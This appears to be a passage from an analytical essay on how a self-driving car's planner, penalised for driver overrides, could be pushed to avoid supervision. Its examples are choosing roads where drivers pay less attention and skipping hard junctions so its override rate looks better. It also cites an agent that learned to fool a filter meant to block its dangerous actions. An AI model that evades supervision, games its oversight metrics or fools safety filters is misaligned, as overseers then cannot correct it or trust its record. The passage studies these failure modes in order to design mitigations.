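The same costs could also lead the planner to favour places where the driver pays less attention. Suppose a driver overrides 30% of manoeuvres on a road that keeps them alert, but only 2% on a duller road where their mind wanders. Supervised driving costs 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 on the first road and 1.2 on the second. If a crash costs 1,000 units and only an alert driver would prevent it, the first road is the better choice when the chance of a crash per manoeuvre is above 0.28%. But the planner uses a fixed estimate of that chance from its designers. If they estimate 0.1% and the true figure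 is 1%, the car chooses the duller road based on an expected cost of about 2, when the true expected cost is about 11.

Removing the penalty for overrides would weaken this incentive but not eliminate it, because an override may also delay the car or keep it from its goal, and the planner penalizes those outcomes separately. Some penalty is justified, since taking the wheel is an effort for the driver. Designers could limit the penalty to that effort and account for the harm from bad driving in the model of what the car's actions lead to. They could also follow Langlois and Everitt's suggestion and separate the two uses of an override, so that the planner takes routine help into account but ignores the chance of an emergency stop.

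Requiring the car to get permission before using a new level partly addresses the worry. The surest way for the car to avoid overrides is to drive unsupervised, and it cannot give itself that level. If each request covers only specific conditions, the car also cannot use a good record on easy roads to gain permission for hard ones. Suppose a car crosses 100 junctions, and its driver overrides it at 8 of the 10 hard ones and 2 of the 90 easy ones. By avoiding the hard junctions, the car cuts its overall override rate from 10% to about 2% without driving any better. Someone who saw only the overall rate might think the car had improved, but permission for the easy junctions would not cover the hard ones.

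Requiring a person's permission for more autonomy would not stop the car from choosing the duller road, because permission does not govern which roads it takes at the autonomy levels it already has. Permission also depends on the person's attention, and people who refuse 3% of a coding agent's prompts may not examine a request for more autonomy much more closely. Such requests should be rare, like the plans that users often reject, and should show how often people overrode the system and where it has been avoiding supervision.

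The damage these incentives can do depends on which actions the system can take. The car in the navigation simulation has five actions, and none of them disables the brake or hides anything from the driver. A software agent that writes its own commands has far more ways to avoid a check. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the automatic filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Designers of such an agent need to keep the means of stopping it outside its reach, as well as ask a person before giving it more freedom.
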